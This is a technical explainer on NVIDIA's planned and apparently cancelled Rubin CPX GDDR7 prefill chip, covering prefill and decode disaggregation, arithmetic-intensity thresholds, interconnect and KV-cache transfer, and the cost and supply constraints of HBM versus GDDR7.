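# NVIDIA Rubin CPX: a prompt-processing chip with GDDR7 memory, and what it shows about the limits of HBM

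## What NVIDIA announced in September 2025

Rubin CPX is a data-center GPU that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 9 September 2025 at the AI Infra Summit in California. GPUs (graphics processing units) do many simple calculations at once, and most large AI models run on them. NVIDIA designed Rubin CPX specifically to process very long prompts, such as a whole codebase or an hour of video, before the model starts to answer. NVIDIA planned to use GDDR7, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, instead of the expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its other large AI chips, and to release the chip at the end of 2026.

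NVIDIA dropped the chip from its roadmap in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's report from the company's GTC conference, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Later reports conflict. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reported in late summer that the chip would return in early 2027 with HBM, but in November *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), on the small Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reported that NVIDIA had confirmed the cancellation. The September 2025 specifications therefore describe a planned chip.

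### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Video becomes tokens too, and NVIDIA (2025) said in its announcement that an hour of video can take up to 1 million tokens.

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases: prefill, which NVIDIA calls the context phase, and decode, which it calls the generation phase. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer. The chip can work on the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Users experience prefill as the wait for the first word, and decode determines how quickly the remaining words appear. Habert and Parienté (2025) pair the phases with "time to first token" and "inter-token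 latency" in a set of NVIDIA slides, *Inference in the Age of Reasoning Models*.

The KV cache connects prefill and decode. For every token, the model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, computes a key and a value. The key helps determine how much that token matters to a later one, and the value holds the information that the later token takes from it. Prefill computes and stores the keys and values for the whole prompt. Every decode step reads the cache and adds an entry. For a long text in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the cache can take tens of gigabytes, according to Jain in *NVIDIA Unveils Roadmap at AI Infra Summit*, and a rack that serves many users at once can hold several terabytes of it.

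Prefill mostly needs arithmetic, while decode mostly needs fast memory, so operators can run them on separate chips and send the KV cache from one to the other. This method, called disaggregated inference, was already common when NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX. EE Times' *Nvidia Specializes GPU for First Stage of Transformer Inference* (2025) reports that some cloud companies were using smaller, cheaper GPUs for prefill. In the same article, NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck said the split could yield two to four times as many tokens on models like Llama with existing GPUs. Rubin CPX would have been NVIDIA's first chip designed for one side of the split.

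### HBM and GDDR7

Both memories are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The difference lies in how the memory connects to the processor.

Manufacturers make HBM by stacking thin DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) and running connections vertically through the stack. The stacks sit beside the processor in the same package, on a shared layer of very fine wiring. Assembling such a package takes advanced techniques, the best known of which is CoWoS, from the chipmaker TSMC. This design allows a very large number of data lines. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an article by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the standard Rubin GPU, the R200, has eight stacks of twelve dies, with 2,048 lines per stack. At 10 gigabits per second each, the 16,384 lines together move about 20.5 TB/s.

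GDDR7 chips are separate parts on the circuit board around the processor. Wires on a board are much coarser than wires inside a package, so there is room for far fewer of them, and each has to run faster. Rubin CPX was to have 512 lines at 32 gigabits per second:

512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 TB/s.

Each of the Rubin CPX's memory data lines would have been about three times as fast as one of the R200's, but the R200 has 32 times as many, which gives it about ten times the memory bandwidth.

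### The chip

NVIDIA promised that Rubin CPX would have a single large die, up to 30 petaflops of compute in its 4-bit number format NVFP4 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), 128 GB of GDDR7, and built-in video encoders and decoders. It also promised attention three times as fast as on its previous generation of racks, the GB300 NVL72. Most of the other figures come from *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), an analysis SemiAnalysis published the next day. It gives the dense speed, memory bandwidth and type of link, and estimates the power. The table compares the planned chip with the R200, whose power figure is an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate.

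| | Rubin CPX (as planned) | R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| NVFP4 speed, sparse | 30 petaflops | 50 petaflops |
| NVFP4 speed, dense | 20 petaflops | 33.3 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 2 TB/s | 20.5 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs | PCIe Gen 6, about 1 terabit/s each way | NVLink, 14.4 terabits/s each way |
| Power | about 800 W | about 1,800 W |

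So the chip would have had 60% of the R200's arithmetic speed with a tenth of its memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA did not say whether its 30-petaflop figure was sparse or dense. Patel and colleagues took it to be sparse, meaning that it assumes the chip can skip some operations, and arrived at a dense figure of 20 petaflops, with every operation performed. The dense figure is safer to use because, by their account, sparsity has never delivered the gains that chipmakers promise. It is still a peak, and they doubted that a chip of about 800 W could stay anywhere near it for long, because they thought the chip could not draw more than about one watt per square millimetre.

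Per die, Rubin CPX was faster than the R200, with 20 dense petaflops against 16.7. SemiAnalysis guessed that NVIDIA had removed circuits for high-precision arithmetic to make room for more 4-bit units, as it had done in the previous generation.

It was unclear whether Rubin CPX shared its die with NVIDIA's next graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new CPX GPU aims to change the game in AI inference* identified eight 64-bit memory interfaces in NVIDIA's picture of the die, which add up to the same 512 lines, along with display engines and what looked like ordinary graphics hardware. The article suggested that NVIDIA might use the same die in those cards. Patel and colleagues expected a separate design, closer to one of the R200's compute dies, because the previous generation's graphics-card die had only 20% of the speed of the big data-center GPU, while Rubin CPX had 60% of the R200's.

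ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Rubin CPX is an AI GPU for Next-Gen NVIDIA AI GPUs* gives the claim of threefold attention speed more narrowly, as three times the exponent operations of the GB300, which would not by itself make attention three times as fast. Attention consists of matrix multiplications and a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into weights and has to compute an exponential for every score. NVIDIA's matrix units had sped up with each generation while the exponential units lagged. In an example that Patel and colleagues gave in March 2025, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each took about 1,536 clock cycles on the older Hopper GPUs with 8-bit numbers. If a chip does one after the other, tripling the speed of the exponentials shortens the total time by a third. Real software overlaps the two, and NVIDIA may have sped up other parts of attention as well, so the actual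 gain could differ.

The video hardware (ServeTheHome counted four encoding and decoding engines) would have let the chip decode video, process it and encode new footage without another processor.

Rubin CPX had no NVLink, the fast connection that lets NVIDIA's large GPUs work as one machine. It was to reach other chips over sixteen lanes of PCIe Gen 6, the standard connection inside servers, and from there over the data center's network. This could be a handicap, because large models do not fit into one chip's 128 GB of memory. DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open model, needs 335 GB in NVFP4, so an operator would have had to spread its layers over several CPX chips, each passing its results to the next.

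Patel and colleagues calculated whether the link would be fast enough. Each token's results take about 7 kilobytes, so the link could carry about 18.3 million tokens per second. Processing one token takes 0.074 trillion operations, which limits one chip to about 268,000 tokens per second at full dense speed. With eight chips sharing the layers, each does an eighth of the work per token, so the flow could rise to about 2.1 million tokens per second. The link would still have been nearly nine times faster than necessary. The arrangement adds delay, since every token has to pass through all the chips in turn before the first word of the answer can appear.

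### The racks

NVIDIA planned to sell the chip in two ways. One was a combined rack called the Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX. It was to have 18 compute trays, each with eight Rubin CPX chips, four R200 packages, two of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs and eight network adapters, for a total of 144 CPX chips, 72 R200s and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's Dynamo software would have sent each prompt to the CPX chips and then moved the KV cache to an R200 for decode. NVIDIA's *What Is Disaggregated Serving?* explains that the software also has to track where each cache is so that the chips do not compute the same thing twice.

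NVIDIA's headline totals for this rack were 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) and 1.7 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Both follow from the chips, if one uses the sparse speeds:

144 × 30 + 72 × 50 = 7,920 petaflops

144 × 2 + 72 × 20.5 = 1,764 TB/s

The CPX chips supply more than half of the first total and about a sixth of the second.

NVIDIA also advertised 7.5 times the AI performance of a GB300 NVL72 rack. That implies roughly 1.07 exaflops for the older rack, or about 15 petaflops for each of its 72 GPUs, which is their dense speed. NVIDIA therefore appears to have compared a sparse figure for the new rack with a dense one for the old. Using dense figures for both, the new rack delivers about 5.3 exaflops, or about five times the older rack's performance.

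The 100 TB of "fast memory" in the announcement is another generous total. The R200s have 20.7 TB of HBM4, and the GDDR7 adds 18.4 TB. Most of the rest is ordinary memory attached to the CPUs, about 54 TB if each has 1.5 TB, as SemiAnalysis reports for Vera. HBM is less than a quarter of the resulting 93 TB.

The rack's name also caused confusion. NVIDIA's developer blog listed "144 Rubin GPUs" beside the 144 CPX chips, although the rack holds only 72 R200 packages. Each package contains two compute dies, and NVIDIA had decided in March 2025 to count every die as a GPU. The previous generation's rack also had 72 packages with two dies each, but NVIDIA called it NVL72. ServeTheHome read the new number as a package count and wrote that each rack had 144 standard Rubin packages. NVIDIA has since gone back to counting packages, so the rack without CPX, first announced as NVL144, is now called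 Vera Rubin NVL72.

Power was the main difficulty with the combined rack. Patel and colleagues put its draw at about 370 kW, compared with about 190 kW for the same rack without CPX. Many data centers could not have supplied or cooled such a rack. Each CPX module, including its memory, would have drawn 880 W, so the 144 modules account for about 127 kW of the difference. NVIDIA planned to fit eight modules into the front of a tray by mounting the boards in pairs with a liquid-cooled plate between them.

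The other way to buy the chip was in a separate rack containing only CPX trays, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* describes as one half of a dual-rack system. A customer who already had a standard Vera Rubin rack could have added this one later and connected it over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the usual data-center networks. The two racks did not have to stand side by side. The customer could also have chosen how many prefill chips to run for each decode chip, whereas the combined rack fixed the ratio at two to one.

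### The revenue claim

In its press release, NVIDIA wrote that the combined rack would let companies earn $5 billion in token revenue for every $100 million they invested. The same figure was on a slide for reporters, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Rubin CPX will handle massive context, coming in 2026*. NVIDIA's developer blog instead gave a return of 30 to 50 times, or "as much as" $5 billion. The press release thus promised the top of the range without qualification, while the bottom of the range would be $3 billion.

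This is a sales claim about a machine that did not yet exist, and NVIDIA disclosed few of the assumptions behind it. Buck told the conference that the return depended on the length of the prompts and "some other factors", and that it would be greatest for extremely long prompts, at a time when many models accepted at most 256,000 tokens. Neither the press release nor the blog post gives the period over which the money would come in, the price per token, or how busy the racks would have to be. At $10 per million tokens, earning $5 billion means selling 500 trillion tokens; at $1, it means selling 5,000 trillion. The figure is also revenue, not profit, so electricity, staff and model development would have to be paid for out of it.

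## Why prefill can run on slower memory, and when it cannot

### The path of a request

*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described one of the first disaggregated systems, and later ones follow much the same steps. A central controller sends each new request to the prefill chip with the shortest queue. That chip runs prefill and holds the KV cache in its own memory. The controller then picks the least busy decode chip, which fetches the cache when it has room, so a burst of new requests cannot overfill its memory. The prefill and decode sides each need their own copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

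Before that, operators usually ran both phases on the same GPUs and processed many requests together in a batch. This saves memory, but the phases slow each other down. A prefill step takes much longer than a decode step, so when a new prompt joins the batch, every user waiting for the next word has to wait for that prompt too. Running the phases in turns only moves the delay from one group of users to the other. Some systems cut the prompt into chunks and add one chunk to each decode step. That shortens the interruptions, but the chip has to reread the KV cache of all the earlier chunks for each new one.

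Zhong and colleagues measured how much throughput is lost when one GPU does both prefill and decode. They used NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, with a 13-billion-parameter model and 512-token prompts. One GPU doing both jobs could serve about 1.6 requests per second within the latency limits. A GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU doing both jobs.

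*Splitwise* (2023) added the idea of using different GPUs for the two phases, such as the newer H100 for prefill and the A100 for decode. Its clusters delivered up to 1.4 times the throughput of conventional designs at 20% lower cost. Decode can run on an older chip because it leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Rubin CPX was meant to apply the same reasoning to prefill, which leaves memory bandwidth idle and can therefore use slower memory.

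### How many tokens keep the chip busy

Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can apply that weight to every token in the batch. In prefill, one read can serve thousands of tokens. In decode, each request adds only one token per step, so one read serves only as many tokens as there are requests in the batch.

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read, expresses this difference. A chip is compute-bound, meaning that its arithmetic speed sets the pace, when the intensity of the work exceeds the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth:

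Rubin CPX: 20 petaflops ÷ 2 TB/s = 10,000 operations per byte

R200: 33.3 petaflops ÷ 20.5 TB/s ≈ 1,600 operations per byte

Below that level the chip is memory-bound and its arithmetic units wait for data. (With the later HBM4 speed of 22 TB/s, which *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) uses, the R200's figure falls to about 1,500.)

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Each 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the chip performs 4 operations per byte of weights for each token in the batch. Rubin CPX would therefore have needed a batch of about 2,500 tokens to become compute-bound, while the R200 needs about 400.

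For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, or 35 GB of weights, Rubin CPX would have needed about 17 milliseconds to read the weights once, while the R200 needs 1.7. With a 400-token prompt, the R200 would finish in a tenth of the time. With 2,500 tokens, it would be about 1.7 times as fast, which is its lead in arithmetic speed. A user would hardly notice a difference of 15 milliseconds in the wait for the first word. In decode, the chip has to read the weights again for every new token, so that difference would recur with each one.

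The thresholds are much higher for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek V3. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Each token uses 37 billion of DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters, but a large batch contains tokens for nearly every expert, so the chips have to read all the weights. The intensity drops to 4 × 37 ÷ 671, or about 0.22 operations per byte for each token, which raises the threshold to about 45,000 tokens for Rubin CPX and 7,400 for the R200. Spreading the model over several chips does not change these thresholds, because each chip takes an equal share of the reading and the arithmetic.

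The tokens in a batch can come from several prompts. At full speed, eight CPX chips sharing DeepSeek V3 would have processed 45,000 tokens in about 21 milliseconds, so a busy service could easily have filled a batch of that size, but a service with little traffic could not.

These thresholds count only weight traffic. The KV cache and intermediate results also use bandwidth, which raises the threshold. A chip that falls short of its peak arithmetic speed needs fewer tokens to be compute-bound, which lowers it. For an H100 with 16-bit weights, the formula gives about 300 tokens, close to the 256 in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). For the A100 it gives about 150, but Zhong and colleagues found that saturating the chip took about 512, so the thresholds for Rubin CPX may also be too low.

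Patel and colleagues illustrated the argument with a chart in which the arithmetic units reach full use at about 32,000 tokens. This figure is not a general limit. It lies between DeepSeek V3's thresholds on the two chips and is far above those of a dense model.

### Tests of prefill on cheaper memory

A month after NVIDIA's announcement, *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reported simulations of a very similar idea. On a modeled H100, cutting memory bandwidth from 3.35 to 2 TB/s made prefill 17% slower, and cutting it to 1.5 TB/s made prefill 32% slower. Most of the slowdown came from steps such as softmax, which do little arithmetic on a lot of data. Matrix multiplications slowed much less.

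They then designed a prefill chip with GDDR7, the same 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth as Rubin CPX, and about twice the H100's matrix speed. In simulation, it was 8% faster than the H100 at prefill on average, and its die and memory cost 52% less. Clusters that paired it with a specialized decode chip cost 19% to 41% less than clusters of ordinary GPUs with the same performance. The savings were smaller with a mixture-of-experts model than with the dense Llama 3 70B, as expected from the higher thresholds.

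The SPAD simulation supports the general idea of running prefill on slower memory better than it supports Rubin CPX itself. By the same weight-only formula, the SPAD chip becomes compute-bound at about 940 tokens, a much lower threshold than Rubin CPX's, because Rubin CPX was to have far less bandwidth relative to its computing power. The simulated chip also fell behind the H100 on prompts of 12,288 tokens or more, and NVIDIA intended Rubin CPX for long prompts. The work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so softmax eventually takes up much of the time, and Zhang and colleagues had halved the circuits that compute it. NVIDIA planned to make that part of the chip faster, so the problem might have been milder on Rubin CPX, but this change would not have increased its memory bandwidth.

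*HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an A100 leaves about 97% of its HBM bandwidth idle while it processes a 4,000-token prompt. The paper then tested a mixed system on real hardware, using four cards with GDDR memory from the chipmaker Tenstorrent for prefill and an A100 for decode. With models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, this system served 1.85 to 3.2 times as many requests on time as two A100s that split the phases between them. Per dollar of hardware, it served up to 4.8 times as many.

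The mixed system lost in the test with the shortest prompts. With 512-token prompts and a 4-billion-parameter model, it handled 24 requests per second, compared with 45.6 for the two A100s. The comparison also favors the cheap cards in some ways, because there were four of them against one rather old GPU, and they ran prefill in 8-bit precision while the A100s used 16-bit. Still, it shows on working machines that prefill can be fast without HBM.

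*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a computer search to find the best chip for each part of inference. For the attention part of prefill, the search selected 20 petaflops and 1 TB/s for five of eight models, which matches the dense speed of Rubin CPX with half its bandwidth. The selected memory was nearly always HBM, but the search optimized for power rather than cost, and the best GDDR option available had only 16 GB and 0.6 TB/s. The result therefore supports NVIDIA's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth but provides little evidence about GDDR7.

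A prefill chip also does not solve the inefficiency of decode. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) points out that the arithmetic units of the decode GPUs would still have been underused with Rubin CPX. Companies have since worked on decode. Two of the mixed systems that *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists as adopted in 2026, Amazon's with Cerebras chips and NVIDIA's with Groq LPUs, use the specialized chip for decode.

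### Doing without NVLink

NVIDIA could leave out NVLink only if operators split large models by layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The planned PCIe link was easily fast enough for the 7 kilobytes per token that this takes with DeepSeek V3. (Patel and colleagues' article gives the chip's speed in its link calculation as 19,800 petaflops. It should read teraflops, and the result is correct.)

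In expert parallelism, the chips hold different experts, and every token is sent to its experts at every layer. DeepSeek V3 uses eight experts per token and has 61 layers, so Patel and colleagues estimate 8 × 61 = 488 times as much traffic. The PCIe link could then carry only about 37,500 tokens per second, a seventh of what one CPX chip could process. NVLink, about 14 times as fast, could carry more than 500,000. Without NVLink, Rubin CPX would have depended on pipelines.

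Pipelines make users wait longer for the first word, at least when traffic is light. Zhong and colleagues compared a two-chip pipeline with a system that splits every layer across two chips, which needs a fast link. If D is the time one chip needs for a prompt, R the number of requests per second, and K the speedup from splitting the layers, the average waits are:

Pipeline: D + RD² ÷ [4(2 − RD)]

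Split layers: D ÷ K + RD² ÷ [2K(K − RD)]

The first term is the processing time and the second is the time in the queue. Suppose D is one second and K is 1.6. With one request every five seconds, the pipeline takes 1.03 seconds on average and the split layers take 0.67 seconds. With 1.4 requests per second, the queues grow and the pipeline is faster, averaging 1.6 seconds compared with 2.8 for the split layers.

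*Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study from NVIDIA that came out three months before the Rubin CPX announcement, recommends speeding up the pipeline by cutting each prompt into chunks. The first chip can then start on the second chunk while the next chip works on the first. The simulated GPUs used HBM, and chunking is less useful with slow memory. For every chunk, each of eight CPX chips would have had to reread its share of DeepSeek V3's weights, about 42 GB, which takes 20 milliseconds however small the chunk is.

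Counting only the arithmetic with the weights, at full speed, a 100,000-token prompt would have taken about 0.37 seconds to pass through the eight chips in one piece. Splitting it into two chunks would have cut this to about 0.21 seconds, and more chunks would have saved almost no more time. A million-token prompt can be split into 20 chunks, each big enough to keep the chips busy, which would have cut its time from 3.7 seconds to about 0.6. The real times would have been longer, especially because of attention, but the pipeline suits very long prompts best.

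### Sending the KV cache

Sending the KV cache to the decode chip also takes time. Wei and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B, a dense open model from Alibaba, produces a cache of about 2 GB for 8,000 tokens, stored in 16-bit numbers. A 100,000-token prompt would thus produce about 25 GB. NVIDIA planned to give each CPX chip in its combined rack an 800-gigabit-per-second network adapter, which could send that cache in about a quarter of a second. The 100-gigabit-per-second network that Wei and colleagues used would take about 2 seconds.

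Most of this time need not add to the wait. Prefill finishes the cache one layer at a time, so the chip can send one layer while it computes the next. Mitra and colleagues calculate the bandwidth that hides the transfer completely:

Bandwidth per prefill chip = size of the KV cache ÷ (prefill time × number of prefill chips)

For the 32-billion-parameter model on a single CPX chip, the weight arithmetic alone would take 0.32 seconds at full speed. To send the cache in that time, the chip would need about 78 GB per second, and the adapter can carry 100. Longer prompts lower the required rate, because doubling the prompt doubles the cache but more than doubles the prefill time.

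Splitting prefill and decode can also work over slower networks. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modeled prefill on an A100 and decode on Groq hardware. It found the split worthwhile for most practical workloads even over a 25-gigabit link, except when the transfer took more time than the faster decode saved.

### Agents and cached prompts

An AI agent works through a task in many rounds, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and each round adds to its prompt. Forys and colleagues found that separating prefill and decode raised throughput by up to 1.82 times for agents, compared with 1.29 times for ordinary chat. They describe agents as processing their growing prompt again on nearly every round. Many systems avoid this by keeping the KV cache, which leaves less work for a prefill chip.

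Prefill can become memory-bound when a saved cache leaves few new tokens to process. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, collected records of coding agents that averaged 157 rounds. The average prompt had 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new. The system already had the keys and values for the other 98.7%. On their own, 429 tokens would leave Rubin CPX memory-bound even with a dense model. With DeepSeek V3, an operator would have to batch about 105 such rounds to reach the compute-bound threshold.

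Rubin CPX would also have had to load all the saved caches over the network. Wu and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of the model, has to load about 22 GB of cache for every 10^15 operations of prefill in these sessions. To sustain 20 petaflops, the chip would have needed 440 GB per second, more than four times what its network adapter could deliver. HBM would not make the network faster. Wu and colleagues instead loaded part of the cache through the decode machines' idle storage connections, which nearly doubled the throughput of their online service.

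It may be simpler to leave the session on the decode GPU, which could process the new tokens itself if it still holds the cache. With a dense model, 429 tokens are about enough to make an R200 compute-bound. A prefill chip would still be useful for the first round, or when the agent opens a large file. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) notes that a single long addition to the prompt can saturate a GPU even when the rest is cached.

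### The ratio of prefill to decode chips

An operator who buys separate chips for prefill and decode has to decide how many of each to get, and the best ratio varies a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the best cluster for a coding service had 18 prefill machines and 7 decode machines. For a chat service, which has shorter prompts and longer answers, the best cluster had 8 prefill machines and 17 decode machines. Mitra and colleagues found that the ratio also depends on how fast the answers have to appear. In one of their examples with DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 prefill GPUs per decode GPU worked well when users could accept slow output, but 0.5 was better when they wanted fast output.

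NVIDIA's combined rack had two CPX chips per R200, which together matched the arithmetic speed of about 1.2 R200s, so the rack sat between those extremes. If it had too few prefill chips for a workload, the R200s could have helped with prefill. The CPX chips would have been poor at helping with decode, because they had only a tenth of the R200's memory bandwidth. The prefill chip in *SPAD* is more flexible, with 80% of the H100's decode speed. When Zhang and colleagues moved their cluster from coding to chat, they switched eight prefill machines to decode, and the cluster still cost 23% less than one built from H100s.

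*Splitwise* handles such changes with a pool of machines that can do either prefill or decode. NVIDIA's solution was a separate rack of CPX chips. A chat service with one of these racks for every two standard racks, for example, would have had one CPX chip per R200.

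## What GDDR7 saves over HBM in cost and supply

### The cost estimates of September 2025

Prefill leaves most of a chip's memory bandwidth idle, but the owner still pays for it. NVIDIA raised the HBM on each GPU from 80 GB in the H100 to 288 GB in the GB300 in less than three years. Patel and colleagues estimated that by September 2025, HBM was the largest single cost in the GB300's package.

They put GDDR7 at less than half the cost of HBM per gigabyte. Rubin CPX would also have had less memory than the R200, and they calculated that its memory would be five times cheaper in total. That works out if a gigabyte of GDDR7 costs 45% as much as a gigabyte of HBM:

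(128 GB ÷ 288 GB) × 0.45 = 0.2

The smaller capacity contributes as much to this saving as the lower price per gigabyte. Rubin CPX's memory would have cost a fifth as much as the R200's but provided a tenth of the bandwidth, so each terabyte per second would have cost twice as much. GDDR7 is therefore cheaper only for a chip that needs little bandwidth.

Rubin CPX would also have saved on packaging, because it had one large die and no HBM beside it, so it could go into a conventional package without TSMC's CoWoS process. SemiAnalysis estimated that the whole chip would cost about a quarter as much to make as an R200, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Rubin CPX could force AMD back to the drawing board*. Since it had 60% of the R200's arithmetic speed, its cost per operation per second would have been about 42% of the R200's.

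NVLink, including its switches and the wiring at the back of the rack, costs an estimated $8,000 per GPU, or just over 10% of the full cost of a cluster. A CPX chip would have avoided that expense. Patel and colleagues also calculated that the owner of an R200 doing prefill wastes about $0.90 an hour on unused memory bandwidth, based on the full cost of buying and running the chip. That comes to about $7,900 over a year of continuous prefill.

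All these figures are estimates by one firm, SemiAnalysis, for a chip that nobody had yet bought, and part of its analysis, including the detailed parts list, is behind a paywall. A low manufacturing cost also does not guarantee a low price, because NVIDIA could have kept much of the saving on Rubin CPX as profit. TechSpot estimates that NVIDIA and AMD earn a margin of at least 50% on the memory they sell with their graphics chips, so $25 of extra memory adds about $50 to the price of a graphics card.

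### Would cheaper prefill reduce demand for HBM?

Patel and colleagues claimed that a customer who spends a fixed sum on racks with CPX chips buys less HBM than one who spends it on standard racks. But they also argued that cheaper prefill makes tokens cheaper, which should increase their use, and every additional answer needs decode on chips with HBM. They expected growth in use to outweigh the lower cost, as it often does with new technology, so that the market as a whole would grow.

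A larger market does not necessarily mean more demand for HBM. Suppose an operator uses 86 R200s for prefill and 72 for decode. One combined rack could do the same work, because its 144 CPX chips have about the arithmetic speed of 86 R200s. At a quarter of the cost each, they would cost as much to make as 36 R200s:

Chip cost: (72 + 36) ÷ 158 = 68% of the original

HBM: 72 ÷ 158 = 46% of the original

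Costs fall by about a third, but the need for HBM falls by more than half. For HBM demand to return to its old level, the operator's customers would have to use about 2.2 times as many tokens, which would raise total spending on chips by half. This assumes that prefill runs as fast as the arithmetic units allow and that NVIDIA passes on its savings. If NVIDIA kept them, customers would have less reason to use more tokens.

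Customers who only send longer prompts mainly need more prefill chips, although the decode chips then have to hold larger KV caches. More or longer answers directly increase the need for decode chips. Patel and colleagues also suggested that NVIDIA could build a decode chip with as much HBM as the R200 but less computing power, which would raise HBM's share of spending again.

The market research firm TrendForce saw no clear sign in *CPX and Rubin Integration* (2025) that CPX would take sales from standard Rubin GPUs. Demand for memory then rose without the chip. In May, TrendForce (2026) raised its estimate of that year's memory market from $552 billion to $889 billion, citing agents that query a model continuously and KV caches that grow with the context. When makers have already sold all the HBM they can produce, changes in demand mostly affect its price and who gets it.

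### Why HBM is scarce

DRAM makers print their chips on silicon discs called wafers, and a gigabyte of HBM takes up much more wafer than a gigabyte of other DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22% of the three main makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of the bits. Other DRAM therefore gets nearly three times as many bits from each wafer:

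(91 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 22) ≈ 2.9

By the end of 2027, TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of the wafers for 13% of the bits.

Larger dies explain part of the difference. According to Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026*, an HBM die is 35% to 45% larger than a comparable DRAM die. According to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), HBM4 needs still more space for its additional data lines. Some makers also put a more complex logic die at the bottom of the stack.

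Makers also lose dies in stacking, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing, about 11% of twelve-layer stacks would fail, compared with about 8% of eight-layer stacks.

Only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make HBM in large volumes, and NVIDIA asked them for unusually fast parts. NVIDIA first announced the R200 with 13 TB/s of bandwidth, then raised the target to 20.5 and later 22 to keep up with AMD. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, reported that the 22 TB/s target needed 10.8 gigabits per second on each line, well above the industry standard for HBM4. The makers were struggling to reach that speed, so the first chips would probably get closer to 20 TB/s. Micron was so far behind that *Vera Rubin* called it "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin, leaving two suppliers.

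KeyBanc cut its forecast for 2026 production of Rubin GPUs from 2 million to 1.5 million because NVIDIA had not yet approved memory makers' HBM4, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, a short item on an investment site. KeyBanc also cut its rack forecast from at least 12,000 to 6,000.

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that makers will ship 50% to 60% more HBM in 2027, measured in bits, and still fall short of demand. NVIDIA had planned twelve-layer stacks for Rubin Ultra, the successor to the R200, but in the third quarter of 2026 it began to consider eight-layer ones. Two twelve-layer stacks use as many dies as three eight-layer stacks, so NVIDIA could build more GPUs with less memory each.

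*“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that industry contacts gave the investment bank Cantor the same explanation in August. They said NVIDIA wanted to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs and that makers had already sold all their HBM for 2027. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reports that by late October the two Korean makers were aiming to start volume shipments of eight-layer stacks in the second quarter of 2027.

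### Why GDDR7 is not plentiful either

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also make GDDR7, and they can switch production between types of DRAM. A prefill chip with GDDR7 avoids the difficulties of stacking and advanced packaging, but its memory still competes with HBM and ordinary server memory for wafers.

Rubin CPX also competes with graphics cards for GDDR7. One combined rack would have needed 18.4 TB of it, as much as 576 of NVIDIA's top gaming cards, the RTX 5090. In 2026, the memory shortage affected gaming cards too. NVIDIA decided not to release a new gaming chip that year, according to Ma and Liu in *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*. In South Korea, the prices of some RTX 5090 models rose by as much as 1.5 million won (about $1,000) within weeks, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices in Korea May Rise Up to 30%* (2026).

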